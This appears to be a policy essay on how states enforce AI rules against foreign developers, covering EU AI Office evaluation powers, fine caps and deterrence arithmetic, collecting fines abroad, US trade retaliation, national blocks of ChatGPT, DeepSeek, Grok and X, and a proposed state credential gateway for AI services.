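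By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Days later, OpenAI and Anthropic were reported to be among the recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that relays a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office was not satisfied with the documents the two companies had volunteered about their summer hacking incidents. The requests cover the same subjects as the August letters, so they were probably not a second round. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, presumably because they happened during internal tests, and one of the OpenAI models involved was unreleased. The Commission had announced no fine or formal proceedings by mid-October.

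### Testing a model on the developer's own chips

If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through an application programming interface (API) or other means, including source code.

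*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for access to a model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state while it runs. The Commission can demand access to everything the developer's own employees can reach. It may also set a minimum speed and throughput, and require the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing.

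The throughput rule does most to offset the difference in computing power. A developer that must answer a certain number of test questions per hour has to set chips aside for them, so the inspector can run tests that its own machines could not handle. Access to the hosting infrastructure helps the inspector check that the answers come from the model the public uses, which is hard to do through an API alone. But the tests still run on equipment that the developer controls. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments and is in contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. Running a copy of a model for testing takes far fewer chips than training it, but the Commission would have to persuade or compel a developer to hand over a copy of its most valuable property.

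### How large the inspectorates are

Skilled staff may be scarcer than chips. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many work on research funding and industrial policy. Its initial budget was only about €46.5 million. Christoph (2026) writes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the unit overseeing the riskiest models is small, and that the supply of independent experts who could evaluate those models is even smaller. He cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

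The UK's AI Security Institute has been better equipped for testing, with more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year by its own account. It also has priority access to public supercomputers such as Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has roughly 5,400 Nvidia chips comparable to H100s. That is several times what the two-week re-run above would need. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. Congress allotted it about $10 million for 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute.

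These figures come from different years and cover different work, so the comparison is rough, but legal powers clearly do not match technical capacity. The British institute and CAISI depend on voluntary agreements with developers, while the EU can compel access but has fewer people with the expertise to use it. Money need not be the limit in Europe. For AI systems, Article 75a lets the AI Office recover the full cost of its supervision from companies that have broken the rules, but only after it has found a violation. An annual fee on all large developers would provide the money in advance, and the cost of a few hundred inspectors would be trivial for a company that spends billions on chips.

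### Letting others inspect

A state that cannot hire enough inspectors can make the developer pay someone else to do the work. Illinois does this by having an independent auditor check whether a large developer follows its own safety plan. The auditor mostly reads documents and interviews staff, so the audit needs little compute, but a developer with a vague plan can pass easily. California's Assembly Bill 1405 provides for a registry where AI auditors enrol with a state agency and the public can report misconduct by them. A registry makes it easier to identify bad auditors, though enrolment alone does not show that an auditor is competent.

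*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a larger role for private certifiers. The government would license and supervise several of them, and developers could choose to join one. A developer that met its certifier's standard of care would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. Ball thinks competing certifiers would adapt faster than a central regulator and could try different methods. Because the scheme is voluntary, its force depends on how much developers fear being sued. A host state whose courts rarely award large damages would have little to offer developers for joining.

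Developers have also voluntarily promised to let outsiders in. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators can see internal models and use the company's chips, access that a host state would struggle to obtain by order. But the company can end the arrangement or restrict what the evaluators see, and they may have no right to tell a regulator what they found unless their contracts allow it.

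One objection to all of these arrangements is that inspectors come to serve the companies they inspect. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked the rating. An AI auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a similar reason to be lenient. An embedded evaluator also works daily with the company's staff and may want a job there.

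The usual remedy is to change who chooses and pays the auditor, and there is good evidence that this works. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired their own pollution auditors. In an experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat a random sample of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants went on to pollute less. An AI authority could copy this design. Developers would pay into a fund, the authority would assign the auditors, and its own small staff would repeat a few hundred randomly chosen checks.

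Finding auditors would be harder than it was in Gujarat, where many firms could measure chimney emissions. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and those that can have often relied on developers for access, credits or contracts. The EU's rules require the Commission to consider any contract an expert has had with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months, but such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. Automatic disqualification might exclude most of the people who know how to do the work. The rules leave the Commission to weigh an evaluator's independence against the shortage of alternatives, and give the developer a right to object to its choice.

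## Setting and collecting penalties

An authority that finds a breach can order the developer to put it right and fine it for what it has already done. In *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), the economist Gary Becker set out when the threat of a fine should work. His offender compares the gain from an offence with the punishment multiplied by the chance of suffering it. Becker's basic model has no term for an offender who loses the case and still doesn't pay, which is a real possibility when the company is on another continent. With that added, a fine deters a breach only if:

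p × q × F > B

Here F is the fine, p is the chance that the authority catches the company, q is the chance that the company then pays, and B is what the breach is worth to the company. If p is 50% and q is 80%, F has to be more than 2.5 times B, and if q is zero, no fine is large enough.

Becker observed that catching more offenders costs the state money, while raising the fine costs it almost nothing. In theory, a state should therefore inspect rarely and fine heavily. An AI authority can't take this very far, because statutes cap its fines. This reasoning also leaves out bad publicity and the order to stop, which may cost the company more than the fine, and many companies obey the law without calculating whether breaking it would be profitable. It is still useful for working out why a particular penalty fails.

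### What the caps amount to

The 3% cap on fines in Article 101 of the EU AI Act applies to a model provider's turnover (total revenue) in the preceding financial year. This equals about 11 days of that year's revenue, but if revenue has since tripled, the company earns the same amount in under four days.

CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13.1 billion, which would make the largest possible fine about $393 million. In September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put the company's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, a figure that scales recent revenue up to a full year. Neither figure comes from published audited accounts. At the September rate, OpenAI takes in about $192 million a day, so its revenue would match the maximum fine in about two days.

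Slow procedure partly corrects for this. The Act does not say which event the "preceding" year comes before, but the EU's courts have read similar wording in competition law to mean the year before the decision. According to the dates in the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), the Commission fined Google 28 months after opening its investigation under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. If an AI case took as long, a growing developer's fine would be based on a turnover well above what it had when it broke the rule.

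Whether $393 million is enough depends on the breach. Suppose OpenAI could release a model two weeks early by skipping a required evaluation, and the model would raise its revenue by a tenth. The early release would bring in about $270 million in extra revenue. If half is profit, B is about $135 million. With p at 50% and q at 90%, the expected fine is $177 million, so the breach is unprofitable. With p at one in three, the expected fine falls to $118 million, making the breach profitable. It would also be profitable if the early release won enough customers who stayed. These inputs are guesses, but they suggest that the European cap can deter some serious breaches if the Commission is willing to impose a fine near the maximum.

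The American state caps are fixed sums, so they shrink in relation to a developer as it grows.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time OpenAI needs to earn it at $70 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of the preceding year's turnover, or €15 million if higher | about 2 days, on 2025 turnover |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 7.5 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 7.5 minutes; 23 minutes |

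New York's legislature originally voted for penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but the governor negotiated them down. The lower penalties may still be enough to make a developer publish a safety plan, since it saves little by not writing one. They are much too small to deter a company that wants to hide an accident just before it sells shares to the public. The total penalty also depends heavily on how a court counts violations, because a hundred separate breaches could cost a hundred times as much as one.

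### Making a penalty bite without a higher cap

A daily penalty grows for as long as the company disobeys. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) allows daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily worldwide turnover. A similar rule would cost OpenAI up to about $1.8 million a day, based on its 2025 turnover. But Article 101 of the AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, provides for fines and not daily penalties, so the Commission would have to start a new case against a developer that paid its fine and kept breaking the rules. Daily penalties are also of little use against a breach that is already over, such as an accident report that was filed late.

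An authority can try to take away what the company gained. Under Section 17(4) of Germany's Act on Regulatory Offences, a fine should exceed the offender's economic benefit, and German authorities may go above the statutory maximum to achieve this. The rule does not apply to the European Commission's fines for AI models, and the benefit of skipping a safety test is also hard to price. To deter a company, the authority has to take a multiple of the gain. If it takes only the gain, the company's expected loss is the gain multiplied by the chance of being caught and the chance that the authority then collects, which is less than the gain unless both are certain.

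The threat of prison may deter officers more than the threat of a fine on their company, because they can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, a senior manager can face up to two years in prison if the company fails to answer the regulator's information requests and the manager has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. The EU AI Act has no equivalent for the officers of model providers. A host state also needs custody of an officer to imprison them. The United States generally extradites people only for conduct that is a crime in both countries, and failing to answer a foreign regulator's information request is unlikely to qualify. But a host state can still arrest officers who travel there. French police arrested Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging service Telegram, when he landed near Paris in August 2024.

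Delaying a product costs its developer money even without a fine. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to restrict a model's availability in the Union or withdraw it. Suppose a new model adds a tenth to OpenAI's revenue and Europe provides a fifth of the total. A delay in Europe alone would then cost about $3.8 million a day in lost revenue and take more than three months to match the maximum fine. A worldwide delay would match it in about 20 days, but a host state has no practical way to impose one. European users would also go without the model during the delay, and the developer could blame the Commission.

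### Collecting from a company with nothing to seize

Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes a Commission decision that orders a company to pay enforceable through the ordinary civil courts of every member state. Bailiffs can seize bank accounts, shares in a local subsidiary and money that local customers owe the company. OpenAI and Anthropic both have Irish subsidiaries and many paying customers in Europe, so for them q is close to one, apart from the risk that a court overturns the fine. In 2022, for example, the EU's General Court annulled the €1.06 billion fine that the Commission had imposed on the chip maker Intel in 2009.

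Clearview AI is in a different position. This American company copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. European data protection authorities decided that it had no right to process their residents' faces:

- Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022.
- France added €5.2 million in 2023, after imposing a penalty of €100,000 a day for disobeying its first decision.
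- The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024 and threatened up to €5.1 million more.

These fines total €95.7 million, and there is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of them. The company said in 2024 that it had no office and no customers in the EU, and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. Such decisions are indeed hard to enforce in the United States, because most states have adopted a uniform law on foreign money judgments that expressly excludes fines and penalties. A European authority therefore can't simply take its decision to a court in New York, where Clearview has its headquarters.

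Regulators and campaigners have since looked for other ways to enforce the law against Clearview. The Dutch regulator said it would examine whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025 the privacy organisation noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, which could lead to the managers' arrest if they travel to Europe. In the same month the UK's Upper Tribunal ruled that British data protection law covers Clearview. The ruling revived a £7.5 million fine that a lower tribunal had set aside in 2023, but the case went back to that tribunal, and even if the UK finally wins, it would face the same difficulty collecting the money.

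American claimants did much better. People whose faces were in the database sued Clearview under several state laws, including an Illinois statute that allows damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. The company could not afford a large cash payment, so the settlement, which a federal judge in Chicago approved in March 2025, gave the claimants a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the time. Their claims were similar to the European ones, but American courts could reach the company's property.

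4chan, an anonymous American message board, has resisted the UK in much the same way. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, fined it £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring information requests under the Online Safety Act, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it another £520,000, mostly for having no age checks. The Act allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. 4chan's lawyer said it would not pay. 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had already sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington in August 2025, arguing that its demands violated the US constitution's protection of free speech.

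A larger fine would not have helped in either case, because the problem was q. Clearview had no European sales to protect, and 4chan apparently valued its British users less than its principles or its compliance costs. Among AI companies, the closest parallel is a small foreign developer that gives away a chatbot or an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) and earns nothing in the host state. A company that wants to keep selling there has a reason to pay even if the authority can't seize any of its servers.

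### The Google fine and Washington's response

A developer's home government can also respond to a fine in ways that harm the authority that imposed it. On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA: €460 million for giving its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports services better positions in search results than rival services, and €430 million for restricting how app developers on Google Play could direct customers to cheaper offers elsewhere.

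The European Commission gave Google 60 days to comply or risk periodic penalties, but credited the company with substantial progress. Foo reported in *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine* that Google would probably avoid further fines. The Commission and Google were still discussing how the search decision applies to AI Overviews and AI Mode, in which Google's AI writes the answers.

A high cap on fines achieves little if the authority stays far below it. An EU official put Google's fine at 0.22% of its annual revenue, according to The AZB's *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google antitrust fine sparks fresh trade row*. That is about 19 hours of revenue, while the DMA allows fines of up to 10%, or 20% for repeat offences. A fine of 0.22% on OpenAI's 2025 turnover would be $29 million. With the same chances of detection and payment as before, it would deter only breaches worth less than $13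 million.

Google seems to mind some orders more than fines of this size. In the same month, the Commission ordered it to open Android features to competing AI assistants and to share search data with rivals, including AI services that search the web. Google has asked the General Court to annul both orders and grant interim relief, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026).

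The US government objects to the fine and to those orders. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, argued that the EU targets the most competitive American companies while lending state money to Airbus. He also said that the Android and search orders endanger users' privacy and amount to forced technology transfer. He said in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026) that the EU's fines on Google add up to more than 2% of the EU's budget. Critics also suspect that Europe welcomes the money from fines. Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), an opinion piece advocating retaliation, quotes France's Europe minister calling an earlier antitrust fine on Google "a new revenue stream".

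The Commission replies that it applies the law to conduct. It says that the best products should succeed on their merits and that customers have a right to hear about cheaper offers. Google could read the files and respond before the decision, and it can appeal. The American complaint has some basis, since five of the seven companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and so subject to the DMA, are American. But the Commission selects gatekeepers mainly by size, and the other two are Chinese and Dutch. Some of the businesses that gain from the rules are also American, such as Epic Games, which has long fought Google's app-store fees.

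The day after the fine, President Trump said that he would "immediately initiate a 301 Investigation" and expected a substantial tariff, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says EU to pay ‘very big price’ for Google fine*. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US government investigate foreign practices it considers discriminatory and respond with tariffs. The Trade Representative has to open the case formally, ask the other government for consultations and take public comments, so a post by the president does not start the process. Four months later the investigation had apparently still not begun, since the Townhall piece of 28 November urges Trump to initiate it.

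The United States did announce tariffs on European goods in these months, but on other grounds. The White House announced one set on the day of the fine. It targeted 60 trading partners over forced labour, and the EU chose not to retaliate because the tariffs stayed within the 15% ceiling in its 2025 trade deal with Washington (Corlin and Ruffino, 2026, *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine*). On 25 November the Trade Representative proposed tariffs of up to 15% on EU goods over excess manufacturing capacity. The investigation behind that proposal had started in March, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026).

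Washington has put pressure on the DMA more directly through tariffs it already charges. Penfrat (2026) quotes an October POLITICO report that the United States had again warned that it would keep its tariffs on European steel and other goods unless Brussels softened its enforcement. The report relied on two unnamed people, and the Commission declined to comment. The November proposal also includes an alternative 20% rate on EU goods, which the United States could impose if it finds consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory. The EU sold the United States about €530 billion of goods in 2024. An extra five percentage points of tariff on all these goods would come to about €27 billion a year, some 30 times the Google fine. The cost would probably be lower because some products would be exempt and trade would fall, but the estimate shows why a trade ministry might want competition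 officials to wait.

So far the threats have not stopped the Commission from fining American companies. In December 2025 it fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content. Later that month Greer threatened European service companies, which he said had operated freely in the United States for decades, according to Fortune (2025). The Google fine followed seven months later. The threats may have reduced or delayed the fines. The Commission says it sets fines by how serious the violation was, how long it lasted and whether it recurred, but outsiders can't easily check this.

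The US government has also taken its objections to the EU's General Court, where the Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X's appeal. It argued that the Commission had tried to extend its authority to American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction", according to Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. The Commission replied that it has plenty of evidence and that Europe has a sovereign right to make laws that protect its citizens. The court must first decide whether the United States has enough legal interest to take part, according to International Business Times' *US Justice Department Formally Joins Musk's Legal Fight*. If the court then accepted a broad version of the American argument, AI developers could use that argument too, because the AI Act also covers companies with no office in Europe.

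## Closing the national market to a model

A state that can't collect a fine can still try to stop a developer from serving its residents. If the developer has no office or bank account in the country, the revenue from those residents may be all the state can threaten. A block would also deprive residents of the service, so the threat works only if the developer believes the state would carry it out.

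### From the order to the block

In the EU the process starts with a request. *Article 93* of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to meet its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Withdrawing a model means no longer offering it, and recalling it means disabling what customers already have. The two are nearly the same for a model that runs on the provider's own servers, since cutting off access ends all use. But nobody can recall an open-weight model from the computers of people who have downloaded it.

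The Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can demand a withdrawal without such a finding, as long as the withdrawal is necessary and appropriate. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Recital 164 of the Act adds procedural rights from EU product law, which give a company at least ten working days to respond, except in urgent cases.

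Article 93 of the EU AI Act applies to providers and gives the Commission no power over the companies that connect them to users. The EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation lets national authorities have a website blocked if there is no other effective way to eliminate a serious risk, but it covers AI systems such as chatbot apps, not models themselves. The UK's Online Safety Act goes further for the services it covers. Ofcom can ask a court to order payment and advertising firms to stop dealing with a service, or to order internet providers and app stores to cut off access to it.

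Each of these companies can close only part of the market:

- An app store can stop new downloads, but installed apps and the website usually keep working.
- A payment firm can stop subscriptions, which does nothing about free use.
- A cloud company that resells the model can stop supplying local businesses.
- An internet provider can block the website, but users can get round this with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country.

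### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through ChatGPT (Liguori and Foco, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, 2023). OpenAI blocked Italian users itself, so the Garante didn't need internet providers to do it. The company's managers met the regulator by video on 5 April. The Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) listed nine measures and offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI carried out seven of them by 30 April. According to Blitz Quotidiano, ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after about four weeks.

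Italy's Garante required OpenAI to explain how it used personal data in training, let people object, and offer to correct or delete false statements about them. OpenAI also had to ask Italian users their age and stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. None of the measures required retraining the model. Several applied only to people connecting from Italy, but VelvetMag (2023) reported that OpenAI extended its changes to the rest of Europe and in some cases beyond.

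DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, instead denied that it was subject to EU data protection law. On 28 January 2025, the Garante asked about its data practices, and the company replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to. It had already removed its app from Italian app stores. But the Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) found that the website still worked for registered users, and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data immediately.

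It is unclear whether that order took full effect. ECC-Net Italia, a consumer advice service, says DeepSeek returned after taking corrective measures, but the Garante does not appear to have announced this. People in Italy could evidently still use the chatbot in June 2025, when the country's competition authority began investigating whether it warned them clearly enough about false answers. DeepSeek had ignored the Garante's demand to stop, but after about six months of this investigation it agreed to add a notice. The competition authority accepted its commitments on 16 December, according to PPC Land. The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) describes the result as the first country-specific version of the chatbot. It shows warnings in Italian to anyone who connects from Italy or writes in Italian.

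### Grok in South-East Asia

In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Malaysia's regulator sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January. Fortune (2026) reported that Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia blocked it the next day. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, notes that the authorities said they would lift the bans once the companies complied with local law.

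Malaysia restored access to Grok in late January after confirming new safeguards, according to Marketing-Interactive. The Biggish's *Indonesia lifts Grok ban conditionally*, a weak source, gives the date as 23 January, which would mean the closure lasted 12 days. Indonesia lifted its ban on 1 February, after three weeks (The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026)). Indonesia relied on a letter in which X promised stronger technical safeguards and limits on certain features. The ministry told the news agency ANTARA that it would check whether X kept these promises and could ban Grok again.

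On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that X would block users from generating such images wherever they were illegal. These changes can't be attributed to the national blocks alone, because Ofcom had already opened an investigation in the UK. The European Commission opened its own later that month.

### Brazil, X and Starlink

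Brazil's 2024 block on Musk's social network X shows what a state can do to a company that defies it, though the case did not concern AI. X had ignored court orders to suspend accounts and had closed its Brazilian office. On 30 August, Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court suspended the whole service until X obeyed the orders, paid its fines and named a legal representative. His colleague Zanin (2024) quotes these conditions in an opinion on the case. The news site Congresso em Foco reports that Moraes also told Apple and Google to remove X and VPN apps from their stores. He later withdrew the order on VPN apps but kept a fine of 50,000 reais, about $9,000, for anyone who used a VPN to reach X.

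Moraes also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, to secure payment of X's fines, reasoning that the two companies belonged to the same group. Starlink argued that it had nothing to do with the case, but the court rejected its appeal (Fortune, 2024). Starlink was also one of the internet providers that had to block X. It refused on 1 September but complied by 3 September (Barreto, 2024, *Starlink reverses stance, begins blocking X in Brazil*). On 11 September Moraes ordered 18.35 million reais transferred from the two companies' accounts to the treasury and lifted the freeze (JURIST, 2024, *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts following R$18.35 M transfer*).

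X briefly came back online in mid-September through a technical change that it called inadvertent. It went offline again when Moraes threatened more fines. On 21 September it named a representative and suspended the accounts. It then paid its remaining fines, at first into the wrong bank account, according to Brasil de Fato. Moraes ended the ban on 8 October, after about 40 days (Agência Brasil's *Justice Moraes orders unblocking of social network X in Brazil* (2024)).

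Human Rights Watch (2024) cites Brazilian media reports that Musk backed down because of the action against Starlink. That is plausible, but X gave in more than a week after the freeze had ended. Fear of a second freeze may have mattered, and so may the loss of 22 million users. Action against Starlink would work better against Grok today, because SpaceX, which owns Starlink, has since taken over xAI. A developer that sells nothing but AI models has no sister company for a court to act against.

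### Whether the developer stays

Suppose a developer has revenue of $50 billion a year and earns 4% of it, or $2 billion, in one country. If it left, it would save the cost of running the model for that country's users but not the cost of training, because it needs the model elsewhere. If running costs are half of that country's revenue, it would lose $1 billion a year in profit by leaving. It should stay if complying costs less than that.

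The cost of complying depends on whether the developer can confine the change to one country. It can show a label only to users in Italy, but a rule on how it trains the model affects the product it sells everywhere. Such a rule puts at risk all $25 billion of its yearly profit before training costs. If complying reduces that profit by a share *x*, the developer loses *x* × $25 billion a year, compared with 4%, or $1 billion, if it leaves the country. It should leave if *x* is more than 4%, unless it can make a separate version for the country for less than $1 billion a year. In the table below, a separate version costs $500 million a year.

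| Rule | Cost of complying in this country only | Cost of complying worldwide | Cheapest choice, if leaving costs $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning label | $10 million | $30 million | Comply in this country |
| Training rule that cuts profit by 1% | $500 million | $250 million | Comply worldwide |
| Training rule that cuts profit by 3% | $500 million | $750 million | Make a separate version |
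| Limits on internal models that cut profit by 6% | Not possible | $1.5 billion | Leave |

The last rule makes access to the market depend on what the developer does with models it never sells, so the developer can't comply by offering a separate version in that country. If the country provided 20% of revenue, leaving would cost the developer $5 billion, and it should accept even this rule. Several small states could reach that share by acting together.

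One year's profit understates what a growing market is worth to a developer, especially if a rival would win the customers for good. But a developer may refuse a demand that costs little to meet because it expects other states to make the same one. Companies do sometimes leave. Google closed its news service in Spain in December 2014 rather than pay publishers under a new law, and brought it back in 2022 after the law had changed. A company can also withhold only some of its products, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept a new version of its Llama model out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, but left its older models available.

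### When one market's rule spreads

The second row of the table is an example of what Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls the Brussels effect. In her 2020 book of that name, she explains why companies often follow EU rules in countries that don't require it, and gives five conditions for this to happen. The market must be too large to give up. The state must have the expertise and powers to enforce its rules, and must want stricter rules than other states. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, the company must find it impractical or too expensive to make different products for different markets.

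AI meets the fourth condition well, since a developer can move its servers but not its customers. Whether it meets the fifth depends on the rule. A developer can often satisfy a rule about a model's answers with a filter or some extra training for one country. It is much less likely to train a second model from scratch just because one state objects to the training data. A duty to test a model before release may also spread, because the developer can run the tests once and use the results everywhere.

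A country with 4% of a developer's revenue does not meet the first condition, so its rules should rarely spread by themselves. Italy is a partial exception because the Garante enforces a data protection law that applies throughout the EU. OpenAI could expect other European regulators to ask for the same changes, which probably explains why it made them for all Europeans. DeepSeek's Italian warnings also fit Bradford's account, because they were easy to confine to Italy. DeepSeek also promised to reduce the rate of false answers, which would benefit users everywhere. But Fang Liang of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told the South China Morning Post that technical improvements are harder to guarantee than changes to the interface.

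### What closure costs the state

Human Rights Watch criticised the court that banned X in Brazil for not visibly weighing whether closing the whole platform was proportionate. Many Brazilians moved to Threads or Bluesky during the ban, but neither attracted an audience close to X's (Sahmkow, 2024, *Brazil lifts ban on Elon Musk’s X after platform complies*). People who use a chatbot for simple questions can switch more easily, because a rival works just as well if their friends don't use it. Firms and public bodies that have built AI agents on one model have to adapt and retest them to switch to another.

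The Economist reports a warning from Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, who asks whether a country's factories would still run if America cut off access to American models and data centres. A host state that closes its own market to an American model faces the same problem on a smaller scale. The magazine recommends building data centres at home, so that a country can switch to open-weight models. Building them takes time, since the average wait for a grid connection is three years in Britain and India. The magazine also points out that developers depend on other countries too, because they need foreign revenue to justify their investments.

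Whether the state or the developer loses more can depend on whether users have a substitute, as a rough calculation shows. The developer in the example loses $1 billion a year by leaving, or about $2.7 million a day. Suppose 5 million people in the country use its model at work and each loses $5 worth of time a day without it. The country then loses $25 million per working day, about nine times as much as the developer. If a rival model saves them 90% of that time, the country's loss falls to $2.5 million, slightly less than the developer's. Dependence on one particular model therefore weakens the state's position much more than dependence on AI in general.

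Users who get round the block reduce the benefit of closing the market. Someone who connects through a VPN appears to be abroad, so they no longer see any label or age check that the developer shows only to local users. Others may turn to an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. In Grok's case, a person determined to make abusive images could run such a model on a home computer, and there would be no company that a regulator could order to stop.

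### Whether dependence makes the threat empty

States that rely on foreign models have sometimes blocked them, although sceptics think they would never dare to. OpenAI, xAI and X each changed something within about six weeks of a block, and only DeepSeek tried to avoid compliance by denying that it had entered the market.

But none of the states that blocked these services depended heavily on them. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy acted, and Grok had several close rivals. No country had to worry that its hospitals or tax office would stop working. Meeting the demands was also easy compared with changing how a developer trains its models. States probably block a service when they expect to win, so the record may leave out many threats that governments never dared to make. These cases support the view that a host state can win modest, local changes from a company whose service it can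 replace, but they provide little evidence about whether a state could force a developer to retrain a model that the state's banks use every day.

A state can make its threat more believable by closing less of the market. It could bar only new customers, or delay the closure by several months so that firms have time to switch. It could also keep out a new model while the previous one stays in service, which disrupts residents less because nobody depends on the new one yet. This works only if the authority knows about the model and finishes its checks before launch.

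## Running a state interface that AI services must pass through

A state-run interface, or sovereign API, is a software gateway, operated by or for a state, that AI services must pass through to obtain identity, permission or access in that country. The state could require AI services to get its permission before they act there, and have software check that permission each time. It could use this to try to learn about new models before launch and to punish a breach without closing the whole market. The phrase has no settled use, and it describes a design rather than an existing institution, although some countries already run parts of such a gateway.

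*Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) proposes the nearest published design, a "control plane" for states that own little of the AI technology they use. It includes writing rules into software and deciding which models may process which data. The paper gives less detail on how a single request would pass through such a system.

### How a request would travel

Suppose a foreign developer sells an AI agent that files tax returns for residents.

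1. The developer registers the model and gives the state a local contact and whatever information the law demands.
2. The state issues a credential, a small digital file that names the developer and the model, lists what the agent may do and has an expiry date. The state signs the file digitally.
3. When the agent files a return, it sends the credential with the request and signs the request itself.
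4. The gateway checks both signatures, makes sure that the state has not revoked the credential and confirms that it covers tax filing. It then logs the request and passes it to the tax office.
5. If the developer breaks the rules, the state revokes the credential and the agent's next request fails.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one that the signer keeps secret and one that the signer publishes. Anyone can use the published key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. But a signature can't prove which model wrote the request. A developer could register a cautious model and run a different one under the cautious model's credential, and the authority would have to discover this by inspection.

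Banks and public offices could each run the gateway's check themselves, using the state's published key and its list of revoked credentials, so the gateway need not be a single machine.

### Registration as the legal foundation

Software can block an unregistered service, but registration is compulsory only if a law requires it. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that states already require companies, doctors, cars and pesticides to be registered, and build other rules on that registration. In 2023 she, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry for models larger than GPT-4. Developers would disclose how much computing power and data they used in training, what safety tests they ran, and what they knew about the model's abilities and risks. They would not have to pass any test, and the government would keep the disclosures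 confidential. The threshold was meant to mark the size above which officials no longer know what companies are building, which may be well below the size at which models become dangerous.

Hadfield would also penalise commercial buyers who don't check that a model has a valid registration, much as employers face penalties if they don't check a worker's right to work. Software might repeat the check every time a customer's program calls the model. Penalising buyers would help with the trouble European regulators had collecting fines from Clearview, because the buyer has a bank account in the country even if the developer does not. It would also give the state what Hadfield calls an "off-switch", since buyers would have to stop using a model once the state suspended its registration.

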